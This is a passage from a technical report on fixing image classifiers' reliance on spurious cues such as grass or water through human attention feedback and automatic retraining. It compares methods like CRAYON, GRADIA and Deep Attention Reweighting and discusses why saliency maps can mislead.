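Here *Aᵢ* is the map's value in cell *i*, **r**ᵢ is the position of that cell, **p** is the centre of the left clicks, and *N* is the set of cells in the right-clicked segments. The total loss is 0.75 times the sum of these two terms plus 0.25 times the prediction loss. The paper's introduction describes the loss as based on Gaussian mixture models, but in the equations the mixture is used only to choose which pictures to show.

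The two-by-two map used earlier has 1 on the dog in the top left and 0.5 on the grass in the bottom right. Its centre of mass lies a third of the way from the dog to the grass, 0.47 cells from the dog. A left click on the dog therefore gives a loss of 0.47, and a right click on the grass gives a loss of 0.5.

The loss from a left click can be zero even when the network ignores the object. In a row of three cells with a dog in the middle and grass on both sides, a network that highlights only the grass produces the map 1, 0, 1. The map's centre of mass is on the dog, so the loss is zero, and the user must right-click the grass to expose the problem. Left clicks on two dogs at opposite edges of a picture also direct the centre of mass to the empty space between them.

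### Choosing pictures with typical maps

In *active learning*, an algorithm chooses which examples a person should annotate. Most methods choose pictures the model is uncertain about, or pictures that differ as much as possible from one another. He et al. instead choose pictures with typical attention maps, on the theory that correcting a common mistake helps with many other pictures.

To find them, the software fits a Gaussian mixture model to the maps. This describes the maps as points scattered around two centres, and each map *x* gets a score:

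$$\text{score}(x)=\ln\sum_{k=1}^{2}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

*N* is the normal distribution with centre *μₖ* and spread *Σₖ*, and *πₖ* is the share of maps that belong to that distribution. Maps near a centre score highest, and the user sees them first. If the network recognises most boats by the waterline, the first batch will be full of highlighted waterlines.

The two centres are meant to represent correct and spurious features, but the calculation doesn't ensure that they do. If most of the maps are already reasonable, the highest-scoring pictures may need no correction. The few pictures with a rare shortcut, such as a watermark, would be ranked last.

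The researchers tried the system on three faults. A ResNet18 network recognised boats by the water around them, lipstick by other make-up, and horses partly by the people who appear with them. For horses, the paper shows only example heatmaps, in which the highlight moves to the horse after fine-tuning. For the other two, it compares four ways of choosing pictures. In the first comparison, each method had 240 minutes:

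| Pictures chosen by | Boats | Lipstick, all test pictures | Lipstick, no heavy make-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 80.3% | 82.2% | 73.0% |
| Random choice | 83.0% | 83.0% | 73.1% |
| Uncertainty | 84.0% | 83.3% | 73.2% |
| Diversity | 84.7% | 83.6% | 73.2% |
| Typical maps | 84.8% | 83.7% | 73.4% |

Typical maps did best in every column, but the margin over diversity is tiny. For boats, it is less than one picture in a test set of 605. With 2,560 annotated pictures per method instead of a time limit, typical maps again did best, scoring 1.1 points above random choice on the boats and aeroplanes and 0.5 points above it on CelebA.

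If the network had stopped relying on other make-up, accuracy should have improved most on pictures without it. The last column shows that accuracy on those pictures rose by only 0.3 points, compared with 1.5 points on the whole test set. He and colleagues take the rise as evidence that the network transfers better to new pictures, but most of the improvement must have come from pictures with heavy make-up.

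### Clicks compared with polygons

Sixteen students with some machine learning experience then used the system on pictures of boats and aeroplanes. Each completed four 45-minute tasks, one for each combination of marking method (clicks or polygons) and picture selection (typical or random). To make a polygon, students outlined the object by clicking several corner points around it. Before fine-tuning, the network was 81.1% accurate.

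| Annotation | Choice of pictures | Seconds per picture | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons | Random | 8.66 | 82.0% |
| Clicks | Random | 6.68 | 82.2% |
| Polygons | Typical maps | 7.32 | 83.1% |
| Clicks | Typical maps | 5.31 | 84.3% |

Clicks cut the time people needed by 23% on random pictures and 27% on typical ones. With clicks, choosing typical pictures instead of random ones also cut the time by about 20%, because similar mistakes appeared one after another and people didn't have to think afresh about each one. These differences were statistically significant.

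The choice of pictures mattered more for accuracy than the type of annotation. With random pictures, clicks were only 0.1 points better than polygons, even though at the average speeds a person could annotate about 400 pictures in 45 minutes with clicks and only 310 with polygons. Each clicked picture therefore seems to have improved the network less than each picture annotated with polygons. With typical pictures, clicks were 1.2 points better, but the standard deviation between participants was about 1.5 points. The polygon tool also had no right-click function, so people could not use it to mark water as wrong.

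Thirteen of the 16 participants disagreed that clicking was difficult, while 10 found drawing polygons difficult. Twelve preferred clicks, but some of the others preferred exact outlines, and some found clicking boring. After seeing the heatmaps, 15 said the corrected networks were reliable enough to use. The study measured only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how well the networks would classify a boat on a trailer.

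### Yes-or-no answers

*Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (Lee, Payani and Chau, 2024) introduces CRAYON, which replaces pointing with one yes-or-no question about each picture and its heatmap. For the artificial bird images in Waterbirds, CRAYON asked people, "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" For a smile detector, people saw only the highlighted parts of a face clearly and answered whether they could tell if the person was smiling.

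Two people judge each picture. Its map counts as relevant if both say yes and irrelevant if both say no. If they disagree, the software doesn't use the map. In all, 5,893 crowd workers took part.

An answer becomes a training signal because the software keeps the map that people judged. With *A* for this original map and *A′* for the map of the network during fine-tuning, the losses are

$$L_{yes}=\sum_iA'_i(1-A_i),\qquad L_{no}=\sum_iA'_iA_i$$

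Training penalizes attention outside the area the network originally highlighted after a "yes", and attention inside that area after a "no". The software divides each attention map by its largest value, so fading the whole map doesn't reduce the penalty.

Suppose the original map has 0.2 on the dog in the top left, 1 on the grass in the bottom right, and zeros elsewhere, and both people say no. If the map stays the same, the loss is 0.2 × 0.2 + 1 × 1 = 1.04. If the two values swap, the loss falls to 0.4. If all the attention moves to the empty top right corner, the loss is zero. A "no" penalizes attention only where the original map had it, so the network has to learn where to look from the class labels and other pictures.

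Lee and colleagues tested the two losses by removing one at a time. Accuracy in the worst group of Waterbirds was 72.3% with both losses, 67.4% with only the "yes" loss, and 46.6% with only the "no" loss. CRAYON may therefore struggle with a network so dependent on grass that hardly any of its maps get a "yes".

In a second variant, CRAYON-Pruning, people judge neurons in the layer before the output. For each neuron, they see three image patches that activate it strongly and say whether each shows part of the bird. If most of the patches don't, the software switches the neuron off and retrains the last layer. For Waterbirds, this removed 1,034 of 2,048 neurons. A third variant prunes first and then uses the heatmap answers.

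The next table compares the variants with methods that need more detailed annotations. The first two columns give worst-group accuracy for classifying birds, where the background is the spurious clue, and smiles, where hair colour is the spurious clue. The third gives accuracy on photographs of nine classes whose backgrounds researchers had randomly swapped.

| Method | Birds | Smiles | Swapped backgrounds |
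|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 28.4% | 32.6% | 78.3% |
| More ordinary training | 22.5% | 37.8% | 77.9% |
| GRADIA, with masks | 60.9% | 41.8% | 79.8% |
| Energy loss, with boxes | 66.4% | 33.3% | 80.8% |
| CRAYON, heatmaps | 72.3% | 83.3% | 80.9% |
| CRAYON, neurons | 69.0% | 69.5% | 78.6% |
| CRAYON, both | 76.0% | 84.4% | 81.7% |

Unlike the click study, this comparison measures worst-group accuracy and includes a network trained further without guidance. Surprisingly, yes-or-no answers worked better than outlines. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between all-or-nothing masks and continuous heatmaps, which CRAYON avoids by comparing two heatmaps.

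The comparison on smiles is less fair than it looks. CelebA has no masks, so the researchers generated boxes around the eyes and mouth, which also included the cheeks and nose, where hair often falls. Masks drawn by hand for this task might have worked better. The original bird network also had unusually low accuracy in its worst group, at 28.4% compared with 60.0% for the standard network of Sagawa and colleagues, so it had more room to improve.

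CRAYON needs far fewer answers than this experiment collected. With 500 of the 4,795 bird pictures annotated, worst-group accuracy using heatmaps alone was 69.7%. (The paper's text swaps this figure with the average over the groups, 83.6%.) The neuron variant, however, works well only when people have judged most of the neurons.

Answers collected for one network can also help correct another. Fine-tuning five ConvNeXt networks, a newer design, with the judged ResNet50 heatmaps raised their worst-group accuracy on birds from 66.2% to 76.7% on average. An engineer who replaces a classifier may therefore not have to ask the questions again.

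### Ranking the questions and avoiding retraining

People in the click study waited for fine-tuning after every batch of 256 pictures. Heo, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Cost-effective Interactive Attention Learning with Neural Attention Process*, tried to remove this wait and ask only questions whose answers would matter, using time series instead of photographs. One network predicts heart failure from four years of medical check-ups, with 34 values per year. It multiplies each value by an attention weight, so the weights affect the prediction, unlike a Grad-CAM map. A doctor can mark each value as "attend", "not attend" or "I don't know".

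The 245,000 patient records contain about 33 million values, so the software ranks the patients first and then the values within each record. It can rank patients in two ways:

- *Influence* estimates how much the errors on a validation set would change if a patient were missing from the training data. The software concentrates on the validation cases with the largest errors.
- *Uncertainty* measures how much the prediction varies when the software runs the network several times with random changes inside it.

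Both worked about equally well, but uncertainty is much cheaper because influence requires second derivatives of the loss. For the values within a record, the best ranking was the *counterfactual score*, which is the change in the prediction when the software sets one attention weight to zero:

$$\psi_{t,d}=\hat{y}-\hat{y}_{-(t,d)}$$

Here *ŷ* is the normal prediction and *ŷ*₋₍ₜ,d₎ is the prediction without value *d* at time *t*. If ignoring a patient's age changes the predicted risk from 0.8 to 0.3, the score is 0.5, and the doctor should check the weight on age early. If the risk stays at 0.8, correcting that weight would have little effect.

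A second network condenses all the doctors' marks into a short list of numbers, which the attention network receives as an extra input. New marks change this list, so the attention changes after a single pass through the network, without retraining. The system first has to learn to use the list by training on random subsets of the marks, which also makes it less likely to overfit to a few annotations.

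For heart failure, the AUC was 0.607 without human input, 0.641 with randomly chosen questions and 0.661 with ranked ones. Ranked questions needed 100 annotated patients to match what random questions achieved with 400. A version that used ranked questions but retrained the attention network in the usual way reached only 0.636.

Heo and colleagues did not test image classifiers, and ranking by uncertainty could be a poor choice for spurious correlations, because a network that relies on grass makes confident predictions about dogs on grass, so these pictures would come last. The counterfactual score looks more promising. An Attention Branch Network uses its attention map to make the prediction, so the software could set the map to zero over the grass and show the user first the pictures whose predictions change most.

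### What 500 pictures cost

Lee and colleagues don't report how long a yes-or-no answer takes. The best substitute comes from Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2016), in *We don't need no bounding-boxes*, who asked people whether a box around an object was correct. An answer took 1.6 seconds on average. Combining this with the times from the click study gives the following costs for 500 pictures:

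| Annotation | Seconds per picture | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Polygons, random pictures | 8.66 | 72 minutes |
| Polygons, typical pictures | 7.32 | 61 minutes |
| Clicks, random pictures | 6.68 | 56 minutes |
| Clicks, typical pictures | 5.31 | 44 minutes |
| Yes or no, one person | 1.6 | 13 minutes |
| Yes or no, two people | 3.2 | 27 minutes |

Yes-or-no answers from two people therefore take a little over a third as long as drawing polygons on random pictures. The true saving may be smaller. Borderline cases took 2.2 seconds in the box study, and a heatmap that covers half a dog and some lawn is borderline. At that speed, two people would need 37 minutes. CRAYON also leaves out maps on which people disagree. If each person were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other, they would disagree on 18% of the pictures. Getting 500 usable maps would then require 610 pictures and take about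 33 minutes at the faster speed.

The polygon times may be too low for careful work, so the students probably drew rough outlines. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite 26 seconds for a crowd worker to draw one box, or 42 seconds with quality control. At those rates, drawing one box on each of 500 pictures would take 3.6 to 5.8 hours.

Each method gives up some precision. A polygon records the shape of the dog, though one drawn in a hurry includes some grass. A click records where the dog is but not how large it is. Answering "yes" approves everything the map highlighted. If the map has 1 on the dog and 0.5 on the grass, people may reasonably say that the highlight is mainly on the dog. The "yes" loss then penalises attention to that grass only half as much as attention to an unhighlighted corner. People also make more mistakes about small objects. In the box study, 48% of the wrong answers concerned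 objects that filled less than a tenth of the picture.

Yes-or-no answers can train a better object detector than hand-drawn boxes that take the same total time to collect. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained detectors with 5.8 hours of yes-or-no checks and reached a mean average precision of 45%, compared with 30% to 33% for the same time spent drawing boxes. Drawing a box on every picture gave 51% but took 33 to 53 hours. They also tried a question with five possible answers, such as "the box contains only part of the object". Each question took 2.4 seconds to answer, and this method needed fewer checks than yes-or-no questions but more time in total.

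### Annotations that already exist or spread to other pictures

Some datasets already contain rough information about where a classifier should look. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) uses the traces that people leave while labelling images, which give an approximate record of what they attended to. Collecting these traces requires no extra labelling if they are saved at the time, but the researchers had to repeat the labelling of two existing datasets to get them.

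*Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) uses boxes that mark abnormalities in medical images. These boxes are often much larger than the abnormality, so the method doesn't require the heatmap to fill them. It keeps only heatmap values of at least 0.5 and penalises the share of them that falls outside the box. It treats each disease separately, so a heatmap for one disease doesn't count as correct when it highlights another in the same image.

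When only a specialist can mark the images, choosing fewer of them saves the most work. *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (2026) sends radiologists the most informative and uncertain cases first. It also treats the regions they mark as soft guidance, because experienced radiologists disagree about diagnoses and outlines.

A correction can also spread from one picture to others, as Yang and colleagues' choice of the mouth did. *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (2025) applies a user's correction to visually similar images, but it deals with segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, not classification. With a classifier, this could go wrong if two similar photographs of dogs on lawns had different faults, one involving the grass and the other a collar.

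Other methods do not need a person to mark images. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025), which trains software to imitate demonstrated actions, gets its maps from a vision-language model, and *AIM* (2025) trains a classifier to mask its own feature maps without extra annotations. But a model's own attention is a risky substitute for a person's marks, because if a classifier attends to the lawn, its attention map will mark the lawn as the object. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) used the model's attention in place of boxes to measure reliance on backgrounds and found it potentially useful but insufficient on its own.

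## Checking whether the correction changed what the model relies on

Training with masks, clicks or yes-or-no answers rewards a classifier for producing a certain heatmap. A better heatmap afterwards shows that the training met this target, but it doesn't show whether the classifier is now less likely to mistake a cat on a lawn for a dog.

### How a map can improve while every answer stays the same

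The two-by-two picture from the first section shows how this can happen. Its "dog" map had 1 on the dog and 0.5 on the grass. Suppose the network adds these contributions, so the "dog" score is 1.5, and the "cat" score is 0.8. Fine-tuning then makes the grass subtract 0.5 from the "cat" score instead of adding 0.5 to the "dog" score.

| | "Dog" score | "Cat" score | Margin | Grass on the "dog" map |
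|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| After | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |

The new "dog" map covers only the dog, and GRADIA's attention loss falls from 0.125 to zero. The "cat" map shows no grass either, because Grad-CAM's ReLU step removes negative values. But a two-class classifier's probabilities depend only on the margin between the dog and cat scores, and grass contributes as much to that margin as before. This is true of every other picture too, so the network makes the same mistakes on pictures with lawns.

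Real training may not end up at this solution, but the attention loss doesn't rule it out. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) showed that fine-tuning with a penalty on the heatmap can radically change the maps of Grad-CAM and other methods while lowering accuracy by only about two percentage points.

### The checks and what each can miss

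| Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on data with the same bias | The shortcut still produces correct answers, so a successful repair can lower the score |
| Worst-group accuracy | Shortcuts that nobody has labelled, and chance differences in small groups |
| Overlap between maps and human masks | Reliance that the map doesn't show |
| Human ratings of maps | The same, because people judge the same maps |
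| Accuracy on data without the bias | The cause of the change, if the new data also differ in other ways |
| Adding or removing the feature | Other shortcuts, and side effects of editing the pictures |

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measured how misleading accuracy on the usual test set can be. They pasted pictures of clothes onto small photographs and added a shortcut that matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. As the match grew stronger, ordinary networks did better on test pictures with the same bias and worse on pictures where the shortcut was random. Several corrections improved accuracy when the shortcut was random but lowered it on the biased pictures, so a small loss on the usual test set is no reason to reject a correction.

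Worst-group accuracy is more informative. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* reports it on balanced test sets before any heatmaps, which establishes that there is a fault to explain. But the groups need to be large enough. With 100 test images of cats on grass and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about five points, so a rise to 65% could easily be chance.

Results on both map checks can improve while the model's answers hardly change. In the first GRADIA study, the share of maps that people found reasonable rose by 36 points, while accuracy rose by 0.8. One precaution that takes little extra work is to compute the maps with a method that was not used in training. Dembinsky and colleagues trained on simple gradient maps. The improvement carried over to two closely related methods but was weaker and less consistent for methods that hide parts of the picture and record how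 the score changes. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) also reports the largest localisation gains with the attribution method used in training, and smaller gains with another.

Data without the bias can come from a new source, such as a hospital that puts no tags on its X-rays. But the new hospital may also have different scanners and patients, so a change in accuracy is hard to attribute to the tag. The Backgrounds Challenge, one of the datasets that Lee and colleagues used to test yes-or-no answers, avoids this problem by providing two sets of altered pictures. In one set, each new background comes from a picture of the same class, and in the other it can come from a picture of any class. Both sets contain pasted objects, so the difference in accuracy between them comes mainly from the link between background and class.

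### One hundred cats on grass

An engineer can apply the same idea to a single suspect. The following numbers are invented. The engineer cuts the cats out of 100 indoor photographs and pastes them onto lawns. Cutting and pasting may itself confuse the classifier, so the engineer also pastes the same cats into other rooms. Two corrected versions of the classifier take the test:

| Invented results | Before | Correction A | Correction B |
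|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of maps with the cats' outlines (IoU) | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Errors on 100 cats pasted into rooms | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Errors on the same cats pasted onto grass | 46 | 42 | 13 |
| Extra errors on grass | 40 | 36 | 6 |

Correction B removed 34 of the 40 extra errors, while correction A removed only 4. But A improved the maps much more, so someone who looked only at the overlap would choose A.

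Even the four-error difference may be due to chance. Because the model is tested on the same cats before and after the correction, the engineer can count how many answers changed. Suppose correction A fixed the model's answers for seven cats on grass and introduced errors for three others. A correction with no overall effect on accuracy would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

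This test is similar to the spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues used for hospital tags. If the classifier gets a cat wrong on grass whenever it gets the same cat wrong in a room, the score is 0.43 before correction, 0.38 after correction A and 0.06 after correction B. Only the score after correction B is below the 0.1 that they required of a normal model.

A classifier that labeled every image "cat" would make no errors in this test, so the engineer also needs the opposite test, with dogs cut from lawn photos and pasted into rooms. If the classifier trained with correction B mistakes many of those dogs for cats, it either still relies on the background or has started to answer "cat" too often.

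Dembinsky and colleagues show the network the object on a plain background, then the shortcut without the object, and subtract the second accuracy from the first. A classifier that recognised 70% of the animals on a plain background, but gave the expected answer for 85% of empty lawns and rooms, would score −15 points. Cutting out an object can leave its outline, such as a dog-shaped hole in a lawn, so they covered the object with a circle when they trained networks to be unsure without it. Pictures altered in these ways also look unlike anything in the training data, so it is safer to use this test alongside realistic pasted pictures than alone.

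### Whether saliency maps track reliance

These tests matter partly because a heatmap, also called a saliency map, does not reliably show what the model used. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two tests that a map should pass at minimum. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change in both tests.

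Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The maps from the two failing methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without a trained model. Integrated gradients, another method, still showed the shape of a bird after the researchers had randomised several layers, so a person judging that map by eye could have mistaken a partly scrambled network for a working one.

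Most of the tools in this report use Grad-CAM, so its result is reassuring, but passing the test shows only that the map responds to the weights, not that it responds correctly. The result also depends on the measure used. By one measure of visual similarity, Grad-CAM's maps of ImageNet photographs stayed about as close to the original maps as those of the two methods that failed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test also depends on the pictures. In a photograph of a single bird, almost any map that follows edges will highlight the bird. When the pictures combined several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backprop also passed. The tests are therefore more useful for questioning a method than for ranking methods.

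A stricter test removes pixels in order of their rank in the map. If the map is faithful, removing the highest-ranked pixels first should change the model's answer sooner than removing the lowest-ranked first. Dembinsky and colleagues applied this test to a network that had learned to use a coloured patch in the corner. After correction, the network was more accurate without the shortcut and relied more on the object. Its maps also moved towards the object, but they became less faithful. The researchers attribute this to training having changed the maps more than the network's behaviour. The original maps had accurately highlighted the patch that the uncorrected network relied on.

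Maps can also fail to reveal a shortcut in the first place. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, report patch shortcuts that conventional maps didn't expose. They found these by tracing a prediction back to regions of specific training images.

### Models trained to have better maps

If better saliency maps made models more reliable, map quality and reliability should improve together. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested this on chest X-rays with two planted correlations. In the training data, 90% of the patients with pneumonia had X-rays taken from one viewing direction, and 90% of those with an enlarged heart came from one of two hospital collections. The test data reversed both correlations, so a network that relied on them would do badly.

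They compared ordinary training with five ways of using a mask. One scrambles all pixels outside the mask. ActDiff trains the network to produce similar activations for the scrambled and the original picture. The adversarial method has the same aim but uses a second network, which tries to tell the two sets of activations apart while the classifier learns to prevent it. GradMask and RRR penalise gradients outside the mask, much as an attention loss does. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and the overlap is the IoU between the mask and a gradient map:

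| Training | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Scrambled surroundings | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| RRR | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

For both pneumonia and enlarged hearts, choosing the model whose maps overlapped most with the masks would have missed the one with the highest AUC. For pneumonia, GradMask had the most overlap but did no better than chance. ActDiff had the highest AUC, although its maps overlapped slightly less with the masks than the ordinary network's did. For enlarged hearts, the model with the highest AUC had one of the lowest overlaps, though its AUC also varied most between training runs.

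The masks were crude, which may explain part of this. For hearts, the mask was only a circle that excluded the edges of the X-ray, so a map could match it without highlighting the heart. Viviano and colleagues also caution that they used small datasets and unusually large differences between training and test data.

Dembinsky and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with exact outlines of every object and 20,000 training pictures per dataset. Losses that act on the map increased the share of the map on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on unbiased pictures, where the shortcut is random, by at most 1.6 points. They chose the strength of each loss by its accuracy on those same pictures, so the accuracy gain is probably overestimated.

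### Where correcting attention works

The case for attention correction is strongest when the spurious feature lies apart from the object. Viviano and colleagues also built artificial pictures in which the class was the number of crosses, one or two, and the position of a box in one of the bottom corners indicated the class. In the test pictures, the box was in the opposite corner. An ordinary network got nearly everything wrong, with an AUC of about zero. ActDiff learned to count the crosses. GradMask and RRR trained less steadily and never reached the best possible score, but they kept the network from relying on the box. The maps and the answers improved together in these pictures.

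In tests on photographs, correcting a network with yes-or-no answers about its heatmaps more than doubled worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. On the Backgrounds Challenge, the accuracy gap between the two kinds of swapped background fell from 13.0 to 8.5 points after correction, while more training without guidance left it at 12.9. Both results measure the network's predictions, so better-looking heatmaps alone can't explain them. The remaining 8.5-point gap shows that the background still influenced the corrected network.

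When the shortcut is separable, using the mask to edit the training pictures may help more than using it in the attention loss. The most effective single method that Dembinsky and colleagues tried also trains the network on pictures of the object alone against a plain background. This kind of training raised average accuracy on unbiased pictures by up to 4.8 points, three times the best average gain from losses on the attention map. The maps improved only modestly. Someone who has already outlined dogs for GRADIA could reuse the outlines to make these pictures.

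### What a mask can't separate

A mask marks a region of the image, so it can't correct a model's reliance on a feature that occupies the same region as the object, such as the colour of a black cat's fur. Dembinsky and colleagues tested a version of this problem by tinting whole images with a colour associated with their class. The object still had the tint after it was cut out, and the method that had worked best with patches gave smaller and less consistent gains.

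Viviano and colleagues suggest a related reason why networks trained with masks still respond to the background. A filter learned from features inside the mask can also respond to similar features outside it. For instance, a filter for the texture of long fur might also respond to long grass.

Coarse maps blur the boundary further. In a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, each of ResNet50's 8 by 8 cells covers 32 by 32 pixels. A tennis ball 16 pixels wide fills at most a quarter of a cell, and the rest shows fur or grass. Each cell's activation also depends on a much larger area of the picture than the cell covers, so a map that lies entirely on a small dog can contain information about the lawn around it.

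Some context is legitimate evidence. A boat that fills ten pixels may be recognisable only because it is on water, so a classifier that ignores the water will miss it. People may also draw the mask too narrowly. When Lee and colleagues used GradMask with regions around the eyes and mouth to detect smiles, worst-group accuracy fell from 32.6% to 8.4%. They think the method altered the rest of the face so much that the network had difficulty recognising it as a face.

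Viviano and colleagues measured how much training with masks can reduce performance when there is no shortcut to remove. With viewing direction no longer linked to pneumonia, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for ActDiff and 0.50 for scrambled surroundings. GradMask and RRR lowered the AUC by only 0.01. These results show that an engineer should confirm the fault before correcting it. The large losses don't prove that the surroundings contained useful evidence, because a network trained on scrambled pictures may simply perform poorly on normal ones.

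### When another shortcut takes over

Weakening one shortcut can strengthen another. In one retrained concept bottleneck model, "water" and "bamboo" replaced background concepts that had been deleted. Similarly, if most dogs in the training pictures are outdoors and wear collars, a model that can no longer use grass may rely on trees or collars instead.

An attention loss that penalises attention outside the dog's outline should reduce the model's reliance on trees as well as grass. But a collar is inside the outline, so the same loss may increase the model's reliance on it. The experiments of Dembinsky and colleagues couldn't have detected this, because each dataset contained only one planted shortcut. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) more realistically assumes that a model has several shortcuts, and sorts its contribution maps into eight groups.

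An engineer can check whether the model has switched to another spurious cue by repeating the intervention with every other suspected concept, before and after the correction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that adding a collar to 100 cats causes 5 extra errors before the correction and 25 afterwards. If the extra errors on grass fell from 40 to 6, the model has replaced part of its reliance on grass with reliance on collars.

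Worst-group accuracy can reveal the same exchange if the groups cover both features. Two classes, each with or without grass and with or without a collar, make eight groups, and a third feature makes sixteen. A balanced test set of 1,000 pictures would then have about 62 in each group, too few to detect a small change. This limits how many suspected features an engineer can check this way.

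## Choosing between human and automatic correction

An engineer who already knows that a cat-and-dog classifier relies on grass may not need anyone to mark heatmaps. If someone labels which pictures contain grass, software can retrain the classifier on a set in which grass is equally common in cat and dog pictures. The engineer can reuse these labels for every later version of the classifier.

Every correction method needs information that the class labels don't contain. A group here is a combination of a class and a spurious feature, such as cats on grass.

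| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Retraining the last layer | A small set with equally many pictures from each group |
| Removing or penalising a concept's direction | Pictures of one class, labelled by whether they show the concept |
| Editing one layer | 1 to 20 pictures, each with a copy from which someone has removed the spurious feature |
| Attention loss | Masks, clicks or yes-or-no answers about heatmaps |
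| Deleting concepts | A list of the model's concepts and a person's marks on it |
| Counterfactual teaching | Software that alters pictures, and a teacher who judges whether the class has changed |

All of these methods require some human judgement. Someone has to decide to balance the background rather than, for example, whether the muzzle is visible.

### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

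The last layer of a network such as ResNet50 computes class scores as weighted sums of the features from the earlier layers. *Deep Feature Reweighting* retrains only the weights in this last layer, using a balanced set. This assumes that the network has already learned to recognise muzzles as well as grass and merely gives grass too much weight.

In the running example, the two rare groups have 100 pictures each, so a balanced set has 400. Grass doesn't predict the class in this set, so a high weight on grass no longer helps. Labelling the backgrounds of all 2,000 pictures would take about 53 minutes at 1.6 seconds each, the speed of the yes-or-no box checks in the previous sections.

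*Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) identifies a limit of this method. Most convolutional networks average each feature map over all its positions before the last layer. Suppose a 2×2 map responds to both fur and long grass, with a value of 2 on the dog in the top left, 4 on the grass in the bottom right, and zeros elsewhere. The average is 1.5, and two-thirds of it comes from the grass. The last layer receives only this average, so lowering the map's weight also discards evidence about the dog.

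Their method, Deep Attention Reweighting (DAR), replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

$$h_j=\sum_i a_{ji}A_{ji}$$

*Aⱼᵢ* is the value of feature map *j* at position *i*, and *aⱼᵢ* is the weight of that position. With weights of 0.9 on the dog and 0.1 on the grass, the result is 2.2, and 82% of it comes from the dog. A small added module computes new weights for each picture, so they can be high wherever the dog is. Unlike a Grad-CAM map, these weights are used to compute the prediction. The module and the last layer train together on the balanced set, where attending to the grass doesn't help, so nobody has to mark the dog.

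Chew and Wang measured the effect on Dominoes, a dataset that joins a photograph of an object to a handwritten digit that usually matches its class. They replaced one half of a picture at a time and recorded how much the output changed. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total change in an ordinary network, 81.6% after last-layer retraining and 95.2% after DAR. It accounted for 95.6% in a network trained on data where the digits didn't predict the class.

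They also compared DAR with older methods on six datasets. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds, gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest loss. Three other methods have no labels for the spurious feature and guess from the training loss which pictures break the pattern. The table gives the accuracy on pictures that break the pattern, with the best of those three methods in the "Guessed groups" column:

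| Dataset | Ordinary training | Guessed groups | Group DRO | Last layer | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 70.4% | 78.9% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Spawrious (generated photographs) | 89.2% | 95.2% | 95.0% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 69.2% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Spuco-Animals (four classes) | 39.8% | 45.7% | 65.3% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 93.9% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
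| UrbanCars (several spurious features) | 73.0% | 76.0% | 82.2% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

DAR improved on last-layer retraining by 1.2 to 4.0 points, though Group DRO did better on Waterbirds. Extra trainable parameters alone don't explain the gain, because on Spuco-Animals, retraining the last convolutional layer as well helped less than DAR despite adjusting far more parameters. But DAR was no better than last-layer retraining on coloured digits, where the spurious colour and the digit's shape occupy the same pixels. For the same reason, it is unlikely to help when a model mistakes a black cat for a dog because of its colour.

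### Editing one layer with cleaned pictures

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, use pairs of pictures instead of balanced groups. One picture in each pair has the spurious feature, and the other is a copy without it. They treat a layer as a memory that returns an output, or value, for each input, or key, by multiplying the key by the layer's weights *W*. The edit makes the key from the original picture, **k**\*, return the value from the cleaned one:

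$$W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}^*)^{\top}$$

*C* summarises the keys of the training pictures, and multiplying by its inverse concentrates the change on inputs that are rarely active in other pictures. The software chooses *Λ* to bring the new output as close as possible to the cleaned picture's value.

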